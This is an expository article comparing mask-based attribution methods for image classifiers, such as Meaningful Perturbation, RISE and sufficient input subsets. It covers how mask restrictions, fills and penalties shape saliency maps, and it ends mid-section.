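# Low-Information Masks in Image Attribution: Meaningful Perturbation, RISE, Ablation Paths and Occlusion Explanation Compared

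## What a mask explanation is, and how much information a mask can carry

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a number, called a class score, for each category it has learned. Most classifiers scale these scores into probabilities that add up to one, so a photograph of a goldfish might get 0.93 for "goldfish", with the remaining 0.07 spread over hundreds of other categories. The network outputs no explanation for these scores. Attribution methods try to partly explain a score by working out which parts of the picture it depends on. They usually produce a saliency map, a second picture in which each pixel has a number for its importance to the classifier's output. This map is usually shown as a coloured heatmap on top of the photograph.

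Many attribution methods build the map by hiding parts of the image and measuring how the model's score changes. If the score for "dog" drops sharply when the dog's face is hidden, the face mattered to that score. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 explanation methods based on this kind of removal in *Explaining by Removing*. They describe each method by how it removes parts of the input, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises each part's influence.

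For images, a method must also define which patterns of hidden pixels it may try. An unrestricted search tends to find artefact masks, which change the score through their own fine detail rather than by hiding the evidence the model normally uses. Meaningful Perturbation, Extremal Perturbations, RISE, Ablation Paths and Occlusion Explanation therefore use only low-information masks, which can be described with relatively few numbers. Each method restricts its masks differently, and each restriction relies on assumptions about where a model's evidence lies and what shape it has.

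### The sliding grey square

These methods descend from an experiment in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, in which Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a network had located the object in a photograph or was relying on the surroundings. They moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Plotting these probabilities by position gives a map. For a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network predicted "tennis ball" when the face was covered but a ball was still visible. For a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in a late layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the class probability depended most on the wheel.

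The importance of a patch is the original score minus the score with that patch covered. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe this as the patch's contribution when everything else in the image is present. If a photograph shows two dogs, either of which is enough for the label, covering one barely lowers the score because the other is still visible. The map is then nearly blank, even though the dogs are the only evidence for the label. To find them, a method has to hide both at once, which requires a mask more flexible than a single square.

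### Masks and fills

A mask is a grid of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it. Whatever replaces it is the fill (the literature often says "baseline" or "reference"). With x for the image and m for the mask, the masked image is

m · x + (1 − m) · fill

where the multiplication goes pixel by pixel. The grey square is the case where m is 0 inside the square and 1 everywhere else, with a constant grey as the fill. A value of 0.5 produces an even blend of image and fill. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, are wary of such blends: a person half-faded into a hallway looks to a human like a ghost, not like 50 per cent of a person, and a classifier may likewise put the blend in some quite different class.

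Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, tried three fills: a constant average colour, random noise, and blur. Their blur departs slightly from the formula because the mask value sets how strongly to blur each pixel instead of mixing in an already blurred copy. Other methods use a different image as the fill. No fill is neutral. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that replacing a pixel with the average colour does little if the pixel was already close to average, and that blurring may leave much of the original information in place.

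The choice of fill can determine which inputs look important. Sarpong and Commey give a toy model that multiplies its two inputs, and ask for an explanation of its output at (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the fill, hiding either input drops the output from 1 to 0, so both look equally important. With (1, 0) as the fill, hiding the first input changes nothing, because the fill has the same value there, so only the second input looks important. Both answers are valid because they compare the same input with different alternatives.

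### The deletion game and the preservation game

Fong and Vedaldi named two searches that can be done with a mask and a fill. The deletion game is the search for the smallest region whose removal sharply lowers the class score, which identifies evidence the classifier needs. The preservation game is the search for the smallest region that keeps the class score when everything else is removed, which identifies evidence that is sufficient by itself.

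Sagemüller and Verdier found that the features that destroy the score fastest are often not the ones that sustain it longest, although they had expected the two to be roughly the same. Some images contain so much evidence for the class that almost any part of it is enough, so the choice of what to preserve longest is nearly arbitrary. In others, the classification is so brittle that removing almost anything breaks it, which makes the choice of what to delete first nearly arbitrary.

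In the photograph of two dogs, either dog is enough for the classifier, so the deletion game has to hide both, while the preservation game can keep either one, and the choice is arbitrary. Suppose instead that a classifier predicts "bicycle" only when both a wheel and the handlebars are visible. The deletion game then has to hide only one of them, presumably the smaller, and the preservation game has to keep both. A map that highlights two regions can therefore mean that either is enough, if it comes from the deletion game, or that both are needed, if it comes from the preservation game. A reader needs to know which game produced the map to tell which meaning applies.

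### How researchers score a saliency map

Nobody has a correct saliency map to compare against, so researchers use indirect measures, and three of them recur throughout this literature.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the deletion and insertion scores in *RISE*. For the deletion score, they rank the pixels by saliency, set them to a constant in batches from the most salient down, and record the class probability after each batch. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A good saliency map ranks the important pixels first, so the probability falls fast and the area is small. For the insertion score, they start from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restore the original pixels in order of saliency, so a good map gives a large area. The horizontal axis is the fraction of pixels changed, so each score is the average class probability over the run. Sliding-window occlusion,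 with a 64×64 square moved 8 pixels at a time, scored 0.1421 on deletion and 0.6618 on insertion for the ResNet50 network on ImageNet photographs.

Petsiuk and colleagues use different fills for the insertion and deletion scores. Insertion starts from a blurred image, because restoring an oval patch onto a plain canvas can make a classifier label the image as a balloon. Deletion replaces pixels with a constant, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

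The pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, compares the map with human annotation and ignores the classifier's score. It counts a hit if the most salient pixel lies on an object of the right category, and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is the share of hits, calculated within each category and then averaged over categories. Zhang and colleagues allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object to avoid penalising methods that produce very coarse maps. They also reported results on a difficult subset of images, where the target covers less than a quarter of the frame and at least one other category is present. This subset is needed because always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.5% on one standard collection, PASCAL VOC07, but 42.6% on its difficult part.

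A high pointing score shows that the map matches people's judgement of where the object is. If a classifier recognises cars by the road under them, a faithful map highlights the road, which counts as a miss in the pointing game.

### Two meanings of "information"

The phrase "low-information mask" could refer to the number of bits needed to specify the mask exactly, or to the amount of image content the mask lets through. The restriction in each of these methods is meant to limit the first quantity, the mask's description length. A mask of all ones has a very short description, even though it lets the whole image through. A mask that keeps only 500 scattered pixels takes thousands of bits to describe and lets through almost nothing.

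A mask's description length in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of masks the method can produce. For a 224×224-pixel image, a standard input size, a mask that can keep or hide each pixel independently needs one bit per pixel, or 50,176 bits. Petsiuk and colleagues instead draw a 7×7 grid of zeros and ones, which takes 49 bits, and enlarge it until each cell covers 32×32 pixels. They then shift the enlarged grid by a random amount of up to 32 pixels in each direction, which allows 33×33 positions and adds about 10 bits.

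| Binary choices behind the mask, 224×224 image | Bits to describe it | Share of the image kept |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel free, half of them kept | about 50,000 | 50% |
| 1% of pixels kept, scattered anywhere | about 4,050 | 1% |
| 7×7 grid with a random shift | about 59 | about half, on average |
| One 64×64 square hidden, moved in steps of 8 | about 9 | 92% |
| One 64×64 square kept, moved in steps of 8 | about 9 | 8% |

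The information in a mask with continuous values is harder to measure, because a real number has no fixed length in bits until someone chooses a precision. Fong and Vedaldi adjust a 28×28 mask and enlarge it by a factor of 8 to cover the image, so they set 784 values instead of 50,176. At 256 levels per value, that is 6,272 bits. This is an upper limit, because they also penalise roughness, which makes neighbouring values depend on each other. A Meaningful Perturbation mask can still hold far more detail than a RISE mask.

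The share of pixels kept is only a rough measure of image content, since a patch of blank sky counts as much as an eye of the same size. In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) measure the content itself. They mask a feature map, a grid of intermediate values inside the network, instead of the pixels. At each location, a number between 0 and 1 sets how much of the signal passes, and noise with the same mean and variance replaces the rest. The method adjusts these numbers to keep the classification correct while letting through as few bits as possible. In a photograph of monkeys, the faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree close to zero. Their calculation can only overestimate the bits, so the network can do without a region that scores zero, though it may still use that region when there is no noise.

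Those adjustable numbers are themselves a mask, and limiting the image content did not keep the mask simple. The mask overfitted to a grid pattern because some layers of a network skip over parts of their input, and Schulz and colleagues had to smooth it with a Gaussian blur. A method that limits one kind of information, in the image or in the mask, may still need separate steps to limit the other.

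The mask itself can also be evidence about the class. If the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, and the mask hides the object, the position of the hole gives the answer without the remaining pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, tested this effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. They turned saliency maps from several gradient-based methods into binary masks and trained a network on the masks alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

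Short descriptions make it harder for a mask to reveal the class through its shape, but don't rule it out. Naming one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits, and a 7×7 grid has 49. Even a plain shape may not be safe. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) raises the possibility that a classifier associates a rectangle with a class such as "box" or "crate". The problem still matters in evaluation. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) supplements its insertion and deletion results with the removal test that Rong and colleagues designed to counter this leak. The test fills removed pixels from their neighbours and adds a little noise, so that the outline of the hole is harder to see.

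### Four kinds of simplicity

The methods keep their masks simple in four ways, and some methods combine several of them. The most obvious way is to keep the mask's area small. Meaningful Perturbation penalizes area, and Extremal Perturbations fixes it in advance. Restricting area alone only weakly limits the information in a mask. As the second row of the table shows, a mask that keeps only 1% of the pixels can still carry about 4,000 bits through the choice of which pixels to keep.

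Requiring masks to be smooth restricts that freedom directly. Meaningful Perturbation penalises total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring mask values, and Ablation Paths applies a Gaussian blur to its masks after every step of the search. A coarse grid has a similar effect because the mask cannot contain detail finer than a cell. RISE relies on a 7×7 grid, while Meaningful Perturbation combines a finer 28×28 grid with the two penalties.

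Occlusion Explanation hides superpixels, blocks of pixels that appear or disappear together, then divides the ones that matter into smaller blocks and repeats the process. This takes few bits. If each division makes four blocks and the search follows one of them, three rounds pick out a 28×28 region of a 224×224 image using 6 bits. The method uses more bits only where it keeps dividing.

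## What the search finds when the mask is left unrestricted

Fong and Vedaldi run the deletion game as a minimisation. For each mask they compute

λ × (area hidden) + class score of the masked image

and look for the mask with the lowest total, where λ sets how heavily the hidden area counts. The search uses gradient descent. For every mask value, the computer works out whether a small increase or decrease would lower the total, shifts all the values slightly in the better direction, and repeats. Nothing in the total refers to evidence. A mask that erases the object does no better than one that confuses the network in some other way, provided they hide the same area and lower the score equally.

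### The cup and the pole

Fong and Vedaldi show two photographs that GoogLeNet, the classifier they were studying, recognised correctly and with high confidence until the search altered them. The first shows a cup. A mask combining constant, noise and blur fills made the network fail by adding fine, structured swirls along the rim. The second shows a pole against the sky. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) identifies the pole as a maypole. With a constant fill, the search should have erased the pole, but it left the pole standing and drew sharp-edged shapes in the sky. Anyone reading that mask as a saliency map would conclude that GoogLeNet recognises maypoles by the sky.

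Both searches still penalised the mask's size and roughness, at a tenth of the usual strength for the cup and at full strength for the pole. For the pole, at least, the penalties gave no protection once a constant colour replaced the usual blur.

### Why gradient search ends up there

For small changes, a network's score behaves roughly like a sum of separate contributions from each pixel. Hiding pixel i by an amount d (0 for untouched, 1 for fully replaced) changes the score by about

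− d · gᵢ · (xᵢ − fillᵢ)

where gᵢ is the gradient, the rate at which the score rises as that pixel's value rises. For some pixels this change is negative and for others it is positive, even within a single object.

Suppose hiding any one pixel changes the score by the same amount c, up or down at random. If a mask hides a solid 50×50 block, the 2,500 changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 50c. An unrestricted mask can hide only the roughly 1,250 pixels in the block whose removal lowers the score, which gives a drop of about 1,250c, or 25 times the effect for half the area. Real networks are not linear and neighbouring pixels are not independent, so the ratio is only illustrative, but it shows why a search that penalises mask area tends to find a speckled pattern rather than a solid shape.

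Adversarial examples work in the same way. They are images with changes too slight for a person to notice that still make a classifier give the wrong answer. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, warn that masks can also introduce almost invisible artefacts that completely destroy the original prediction. Fong and Vedaldi find such failures unsurprising because a network learns from natural photographs, where these patterns almost never occur, so training does little to determine how it responds to them.

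The fill matters because the contrast (xᵢ − fillᵢ) determines how much the mask can change each pixel. A constant fill of average grey differs from blue sky at every pixel, so the mask can create any shape there, and the same is true of noise. Blurring barely changes a clear sky, so a mask with a blurred fill can create almost no shape there. Blur is only a partial remedy, since the blurred copy still differs from the original at edges, such as the rim of a cup. Dabkowski and Gal also favour blur but still find it necessary to encourage smooth masks.

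In the supplementary materials to their paper, Fong and Vedaldi start the search with a disc-shaped mask in the centre of the image and soften its edge so that the outline does not trigger artefacts. They also found artefacts harder to avoid in the preservation game. If the network gives the class a low score to begin with, it may be difficult to raise that score without introducing them.

### Sufficient input subsets

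The swirls and the shapes in the sky come from blending in a fill. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) instead used binary masks, where each pixel either keeps its original value or takes the dataset's average colour. They looked for sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of pixels that keep the class probability above a chosen threshold when everything else is hidden. This is the preservation game with no limit on the mask's shape.

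The search starts from the full image. It tries hiding each remaining pixel in turn, permanently hides the one whose removal lowers the predicted class's probability least, and repeats until every pixel is hidden. It then restores the pixels, starting with the last one hidden, until the probability reaches the threshold. This is practical for CIFAR-10, whose images have 1,024 pixels, but a single 299×299 ImageNet photograph would need about four billion runs of the network. For ImageNet, the search therefore ranks the pixels by gradient and hides 100 at a time.

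On CIFAR-10, three networks needed on average only 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or about 22 to 26 pixels, to keep their confidence at 99% or above. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed about 9% to maintain 90% confidence. This share varied widely between classes, for example 1.1% for "bearskin" and 40% for "English foxhound". The pixels were often outside the object. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table behind it, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

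People could barely recognize images from these subsets. Four participants classified 100 CIFAR-10 images with at least half the pixels hidden. Their accuracy was 19.2% with 5% of the pixels visible, compared with 10% for guessing, and rose to 40% with 30% visible and 68.2% with half visible. Carter and colleagues call it "overinterpretation" when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in regions with no meaningful content.

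The researchers tested whether a confident prediction from 25 pixels was just a quirk of one network. They trained new networks on only the selected pixels, keeping 5% of each CIFAR-10 image and 10% of each ImageNet image, and compared them with networks trained on randomly chosen pixels.

| Trained on | Tested on | CIFAR-10 (ResNet18) | ImageNet (Inception v3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 95.2% | 77.2% |
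| Full images | Selected pixels | 94.8% | 73.9% |
| Full images | Random pixels | 10.1% | 0.8% |
| Selected pixels | Selected pixels | 95.0% | 71.4% |
| Random pixels | Random pixels | 51.3% | 64.5% |

The second row is less striking than it looks, because the pixels were selected to preserve whatever the original network predicted. Carter and colleagues base their argument on the fourth row, where new networks trained on the selected pixels did well on unseen test images. They take this to show that the pixels hold real statistical patterns in the data. The case is weaker on ImageNet, where networks trained on random pixels came within seven points of those trained on selected pixels. When the correct label only had to be among the network's top five guesses, random pixels did slightly better, at 85.4% against 83.7%.

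### When the choice of pixels gives away the answer

The positions of the kept pixels may also explain the fourth row. The original network chose those pixels to support its own prediction, in the test images as well as the training images. Specifying 51 pixels out of 1,024 takes about 290 bits, while naming one of ten classes takes 3.3, so the positions could easily encode the class.

One result in Carter and colleagues' supplement suggests that the selected pixels pass on some of the selecting network's answer. ResNet20, the smallest of their networks, scores 92.5% on full CIFAR-10 images. It scores 94.9% when trained and tested on only the 5% of pixels that the stronger ResNet18 selected. ResNet18 drops from 95.2% on full images to 92.5% on ResNet20's pixels. In both cases, the accuracy is close to what the selecting network scores on full images. Hiding 95% of an image should not otherwise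 make a weak classifier more accurate. The comparison with random pixels cannot rule this out, because the positions of random pixels contain no information about the class.

Rong and colleagues, whose network came close to full accuracy from masks alone, set out when such a leak occurs. They split the information that a masked image holds about the class into three terms:

information in the masked image = information in the kept pixels, given the mask + information in the mask − information the mask would add to someone who already has the masked image

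The last term offsets the leak, but it falls to zero if the mask can be recovered from the masked image, because the mask then adds no information. Recovering it is easy with a constant fill, since a small three-layer network could tell filled pixels from original ones almost without error. The mask's information then counts in full, as if it came from the pixels.

Rong and colleagues took their masks from other attribution methods, so the network's accuracy does not directly measure the leak in Carter and colleagues' subsets. But the effect was large enough to make comparisons between methods unreliable. With a constant fill, the ranking of eight methods when the most important pixels were removed first had a correlation of −0.01 with the ranking when the least important were removed first. The correlation rose to 0.61 with the neighbour-based fill from Rong and colleagues' removal test.

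Keeping fewer pixels does not stop the leak. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that a program trained to select features can encode the class in its choice of a single feature per input, if there are at least as many features as classes. A second program, trained alongside it, can then read the class from that feature's position and ignore its value.

### Two readings of the same masks

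Fong and Vedaldi treat these masks as artefacts. They accept that artefacts are interesting in themselves, but they want to describe the network under normal operating conditions, which do not include photographs with swirls drawn along a cup. On this view, a method should exclude such masks from its search.

Carter and colleagues disagree. Their subsets contain only original pixels, and if a model can rely on patterns that look like nonsense, a faithful explanation should show them. If a method favours maps that people find sensible, its users may come to believe that a faulty model works as intended.

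The best evidence for the first reading is that the subsets transfer poorly between networks. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on them. If the subsets held a cue that any such network learns from the data, the second network should have done far better. The location of the pixels can also depend on the algorithm. ResNet20's subsets clustered along the bottom edge of the image because of how the procedure broke ties, and when Carter and colleagues broke ties at random, the pixels moved towards the centre.

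Masks can also support labels that the network rejects. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, took a picture of a bird that a network had labelled correctly with at least 99% probability, giving "frog" no more than 0.001%. They then searched for a mask that favoured "frog". As they restored the picture's pixels in the order that mask ranked them, the probability of "frog" averaged about 71%. The picture contained no frog, so a mask that preserves a label does not by itself show why the network gave that label to the full image.

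Other evidence favours the second reading. Some of the off-object pixels make sense as shortcuts. For example, the subset for a giant panda included bamboo, which probably appears in many of ImageNet's panda photographs. *EXP-CAM* (2025), which also searches for small sufficient regions, describes a wooden toilet seat that a network labelled "paint brush". The region it found was almost entirely the seat's decorative print, which plausibly caused the error.

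One result from Carter and colleagues fits both readings. When they randomly dropped 20% of the pixels during training and testing, the sufficient subsets grew and ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted images rose from 75.1% to 80.4%, while its accuracy on clean images fell by one percentage point. They suggest that the missing pixels disrupt spurious cues. The training may equally have made the network respond sensibly to images with holes in them, in which case the smaller subsets found without it were artefacts.

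The disagreement arises because the pixels that are sufficient for a label may not be the ones the model uses. A subset that keeps the label when everything else is hidden shows that the model can respond to those pixels, but not that they determined the label when the whole photograph was visible. Another part of the image may also have been enough, as in the photograph of two dogs.

Requiring a mask to work on many networks would remove patterns peculiar to one of them, but the mask would no longer explain a particular network. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) makes this point about training a mask generator against a pool of classifiers, which finds regions that any classifier might use. If a model has a fault that the others lack, this requirement could hide it.

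### Minimal pixel sets in 2025 and 2026

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) measured sufficient sets on larger and newer models, comparing 15 models from five families on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their tool ranks pixels by their estimated influence on the label, then restores them in that order until the original label returns as the top prediction. The average set covered between 5% of the image, for a large ConvNext model, and 25%, for an Inception model. Different models also used different pixels. Overlap between the best models of the five families ranged from 0.14 to 0.30, where 0 means no shared pixels and 1 means identical sets.

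Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting. But they note that nearly every masked image they create is unlike anything in the training data, so a large set may just mean that a model performs poorly on the fill. Set size therefore depends on both how narrowly a model concentrates and how well it handles missing pixels. The models with the smallest sets were also among the most accurate, at about 89%, compared with 80% to 84% for the Inception models.

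Carter and colleagues found that sufficient subsets were smaller for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. Kelly and colleagues found the opposite, with subsets for misclassified images larger by about 2.6% of the image area. The two studies used different models and different stopping rules. Carter and colleagues required the model to reach a fixed level of confidence, whereas Kelly and colleagues required only that the label rank first, even if the model's confidence was low. Until someone tests both rules on the same models, the size of a sufficient subset is a poor guide to whether a prediction is wrong.

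Some researchers have tightened the definition. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) looks for "complete" sets of pixels, which are both necessary and sufficient for the label. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses both definitions. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) restricts the search to superpixels and blurs everything else, so it can no longer pick out scattered pixels.

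Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, avoid artefacts without making the mask coarse. Their method, SEAMS, gives every pixel its own mask value and does not penalise roughness. It fills hidden areas with a mix of blur and heavily distorted copies of the same photograph, and it randomly crops, rotates and recolours the masked image at each step. This should rule out fine patterns that work only at one exact position.

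The masks were fairly stable across repeated searches on one network, with a correlation of about 0.84, compared with 0.27 between two different kinds of network. When 10% of the pixels were kept and the rest replaced using Rong and colleagues' fill, which the search had not used, two networks still gave the class average probabilities of 74% and 76%. These results make search noise and a quirk of one fill unlikely explanations for the masks, but do not rule out a stable oddity of the network itself.

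### What a restriction costs

Gupta and colleagues tested directly what simple masks gain and lose. They scored methods on completeness (whether the masks preserve the probability of labels the network supports) and soundness (whether the masks avoid raising the probability of labels it rejects), each with a maximum of 1. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a 56×56 mask enlarged to full size, with a penalty on roughness, scored 0.84 on both. A mask with a separate value for every pixel and the same penalty scored 0.86 on completeness but only 0.58 on soundness. The 56×56 mask with a tenth of the penalty scored 0.87 on completeness and 0.65 on soundness.

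They also prove a simple version of the result for a linear classifier. A mask that can keep any inputs can keep just those that favour the wrong label. But if the inputs are randomly shuffled and the mask must keep one unbroken stretch of them, a long enough stretch will almost always favour the same label as the whole input, because the contributions average out, as they do in the solid 50×50 block.

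This justifies simple masks without appealing to what people find natural. Gupta and colleagues grant that a pattern which looks like an artefact to a person may matter to the network, and the small loss in completeness is consistent with that. But their scores are averages over photographs and do not show what happens with a model that depends on faint, scattered marks. A coarse mask cannot hide such marks without also hiding everything around them.

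## Meaningful Perturbation: penalties on size and roughness

Fong and Vedaldi designed Meaningful Perturbation to discourage artefact masks in the deletion game. They treat an explanation as a rule that predicts how a classifier will respond, and they judge the rule by how often its predictions hold. One rule might be that the classifier gives the same answer when the image is rotated. A deletion mask provides another rule, that blurring a particular region will make the class score collapse. If the collapse depends on one exact pattern of mask values, the rule predicts the response to one altered image and very little else. Fong and Vedaldi therefore look for masks that keep working after small changes. They shift the image during the search, build the mask on a coarse grid, and penalise roughness as well as size.

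### Three fills and two objectives

The constant and noise fills blend with the image in proportion to the mask value. With blur, each pixel becomes a weighted average of its surroundings, with weights that fall away in a bell curve of width

σ = 10 × (1 − m) pixels

At m = 1 the blur width is zero and the pixel keeps its value. At m = 0 the average covers an area roughly 40 pixels across. The 2017 paper gives the width as 10 × m, which would blur the pixels the mask should keep and contradicts the formulas for the other two fills. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) uses 1 − m in place of m.

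With f for the class probability and Σ for a sum over the whole mask, the deletion game minimises

λ × Σ(1 − m) + f(masked image)

and the preservation game minimises

λ × Σm − f(masked image)

Ideally, each mask value would be 0 or 1, and the size penalty would count the hidden pixels. But gradient descent needs quantities that change gradually, and Covert and colleagues note that the method replaces the binary mask and the count with a continuous mask and a continuous sum. A half-hidden pixel therefore adds half as much to the penalty as a fully hidden one. Fong and Vedaldi mostly use the deletion game, whose heatmaps looked better to them.

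### The full search

The complete deletion objective has three terms:

λ₁ × Σ(1 − m) + λ₂ × Σ|∇m|^β + average over shifts τ of f(image shifted by τ, masked with M)

Here m is a grid of 28×28 values, and M is the full-size mask made from it. The symbol |∇m| stands for the size of the change between a cell and its neighbours, so the middle term is a total-variation penalty with an exponent β. The default settings are λ₁ = 0.0001, λ₂ = 0.01 and β = 3. The search for one photograph runs as follows:

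1. Start with a blurred disc over the centre of the image, just large enough to suppress the class score.
2. Enlarge the 28×28 grid by a factor of 8, to 224×224 pixels, and smooth it with a Gaussian blur 5 pixels wide.
3. Shift the photograph by a random 0 to 3 pixels, blur it where the mask says to, and run the classifier.
4. Adjust all 784 values with Adam, a form of gradient descent that sets a separate step size for each value.
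5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until 300 adjustments are complete.

Each round draws one shift, and the draws average out over many rounds, so the full average over shifts never has to be computed. The sliding-square occlusion that Fong and Vedaldi compared with their method needed 784 runs of the classifier per image, though each run took less computation because it required no gradients.

### What the penalties favour

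A row of ten cells is enough to show how the two penalties work. Each row in the table hides the same total amount.

| Mask (1 = keep, 0 = hide) | Amount hidden | Roughness at β = 3 | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.0203 |
| 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.0603 |
| 1 1 ½ 0 0 ½ 1 1 1 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.0053 |

Three adjacent hidden cells have two edges, one on each side, while three scattered cells have six. The size penalty is 0.0003 for both masks, but at the paper's weights, roughness adds 0.02 to the first and 0.06 to the second. The search will therefore choose the scattered mask only if it lowers the class probability by at least 0.04 more than the adjacent one. On the full grid, an isolated cell has four edges instead of two, which further increases the penalty for scattering.

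The third row shows the effect of the exponent β. With β = 3, a single step from 1 to 0 has a penalty of 1³ = 1, while two half-steps have a total penalty of 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25. With β = 1, both penalties would be 1, so the term would not favor a gradual edge. In general, splitting an edge into n equal steps divides its penalty by n² when β is 3.

The exponent β comes from earlier work on reconstructing pictures from a network's internal values. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), the reconstructions made with β = 1 contained isolated spikes. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) explain the spikes in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*. Ordinary total variation depends on how much the brightness changes along a path, however abruptly, so the picture with the lowest penalty concentrates its changes in a small perimeter. Raising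 β to 1.5 or 2 removed the spikes but made the picture blurrier. Fong and Vedaldi wanted this blurriness in their masks, although it is a drawback in a photograph.

At these settings, one full step between neighbouring cells adds 0.01 to the penalty, as much as blurring 100 cells. Blurring the whole picture creates no edges, so it adds only the size penalty of 784 × 0.0001, or about 0.078 in class probability. A solid 7×7 block with sharp edges has a larger penalty, about 0.28, nearly all of it from roughness. If the block's edges fade over four cells, the roughness penalty drops to about a sixteenth and the total to about 0.02. The size penalty mainly trims regions that contribute nothing, and the roughness penalty limits the shapes the mask can take.

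Fong and colleagues later criticised this arrangement because class response, mask area and smoothness have no common unit, so different weights produce different masks with no clear way to compare them. Their successor method fixes the area in advance. The 2017 penalty weights also depended on the size of the grid. When Fong and Vedaldi masked layers inside the VGG-16 network instead of the photograph, they used λ₁ = 0.00005 for a 112×112 layer and 0.01 for a 7×7 layer, with a lighter roughness penalty on the smallest grid.

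### What the grid, the smoothing and the jitter add

The exponent that favours gradual edges also makes the penalty on faint patterns very small. If the cells of a checkerboard over the whole 28×28 grid alternate between 1 and 0, the roughness penalty is about 15, far more than any drop in probability could offset. If they alternate between 1 and 0.9, each difference is a tenth as large and adds a thousandth as much, so the penalty falls to about 0.015. Adversarial examples rely on faint patterns, so the roughness penalty alone would be weak protection against them.

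The coarse grid and the smoothing limit how fine the mask's detail can be. No cell is narrower than 8 pixels, which rules out pixel-by-pixel speckle. The Gaussian blur then reduces a cell-by-cell checkerboard to a few per cent of its original contrast, however strong that contrast was. The blur also weakens small holes. If the grid hides one cell completely and keeps its neighbours, the full-size mask hides the centre of that cell by only about 30%. A 3×3 block of hidden cells reaches about 95% at its centre, so in practice the smallest region that the method can hide almost completely is about 24 pixels wide, or a tenth of the width of the image.

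Random jitter removes masks that work only when they line up with particular pixels. The photograph shifts while the mask stays fixed, so a pattern tuned to one alignment loses its effect at the others. Mahendran and Vedaldi had used jitter without a mask to get crisper reconstructions, whereas Fong and Vedaldi use it to test whether the rule generalises. Jitter probably contributes the least of these devices once the mask is smoothed, since a smoothed mask hardly varies over three pixels. Fong and Vedaldi did not remove the devices one at a time, so their separate contributions can only be inferred.

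### The starting mask and the stopping point

The search can end at many different masks, depending on where it starts. Fong and Vedaldi tried starting from random values and from uniform masks before settling on a disc. They tested radii from 0 to 175 pixels in steps of 5 and took the smallest that removed at least 99% of the score, with the original image set at 100% and the fully blurred image at 0%. If no disc did so, the search started with the whole image hidden.

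Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, argue that this disc strongly biases the search towards a certain type of explanation. ImageNet photographs tend to have their subject near the middle, so the search starts close to a plausible answer before using the classifier's gradients. When they replaced the disc with random starting values, the maps changed with the random seed. They ran their tests on 1,735 ImageNet photographs, using GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, and a version of each trained to resist adversarial noise.

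Other settings mattered more than the seed. Bansal and colleagues compared the default 300 steps with 10, 150 and 450, and the default blur width of 10 with 5 and 30. Changing the number of steps moved the average insertion score 74 times as much as changing the seed, and changing the blur width moved it almost 17 times as much. The 74-fold figure includes runs of only 10 steps, which few users would choose, so it overstates the uncertainty in ordinary use.

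On the ResNet trained to resist adversarial noise, the search settled within about 10 steps, and a stronger blur made the maps smoother and more compact. On the ordinary ResNet, the maps kept changing with the number of steps, and a stronger blur made them noisier and sparser. This difference suggests that the penalties do not remove all artefacts. Some of the instability may well come from fine patterns that the ordinary network responds to and that the penalties only weaken.

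### Testing a mask by hand

Anyone can check a deletion mask by editing the photograph. In Fong and Vedaldi's photograph of a flute player, blurring the instrument with the mask lowers the "flute" probability from 0.9973 to 0.0007. This drop is not very informative, because the search selects masks that produce one. The cases where Fong and Vedaldi replaced the mask with a plain rectangle are more interesting.

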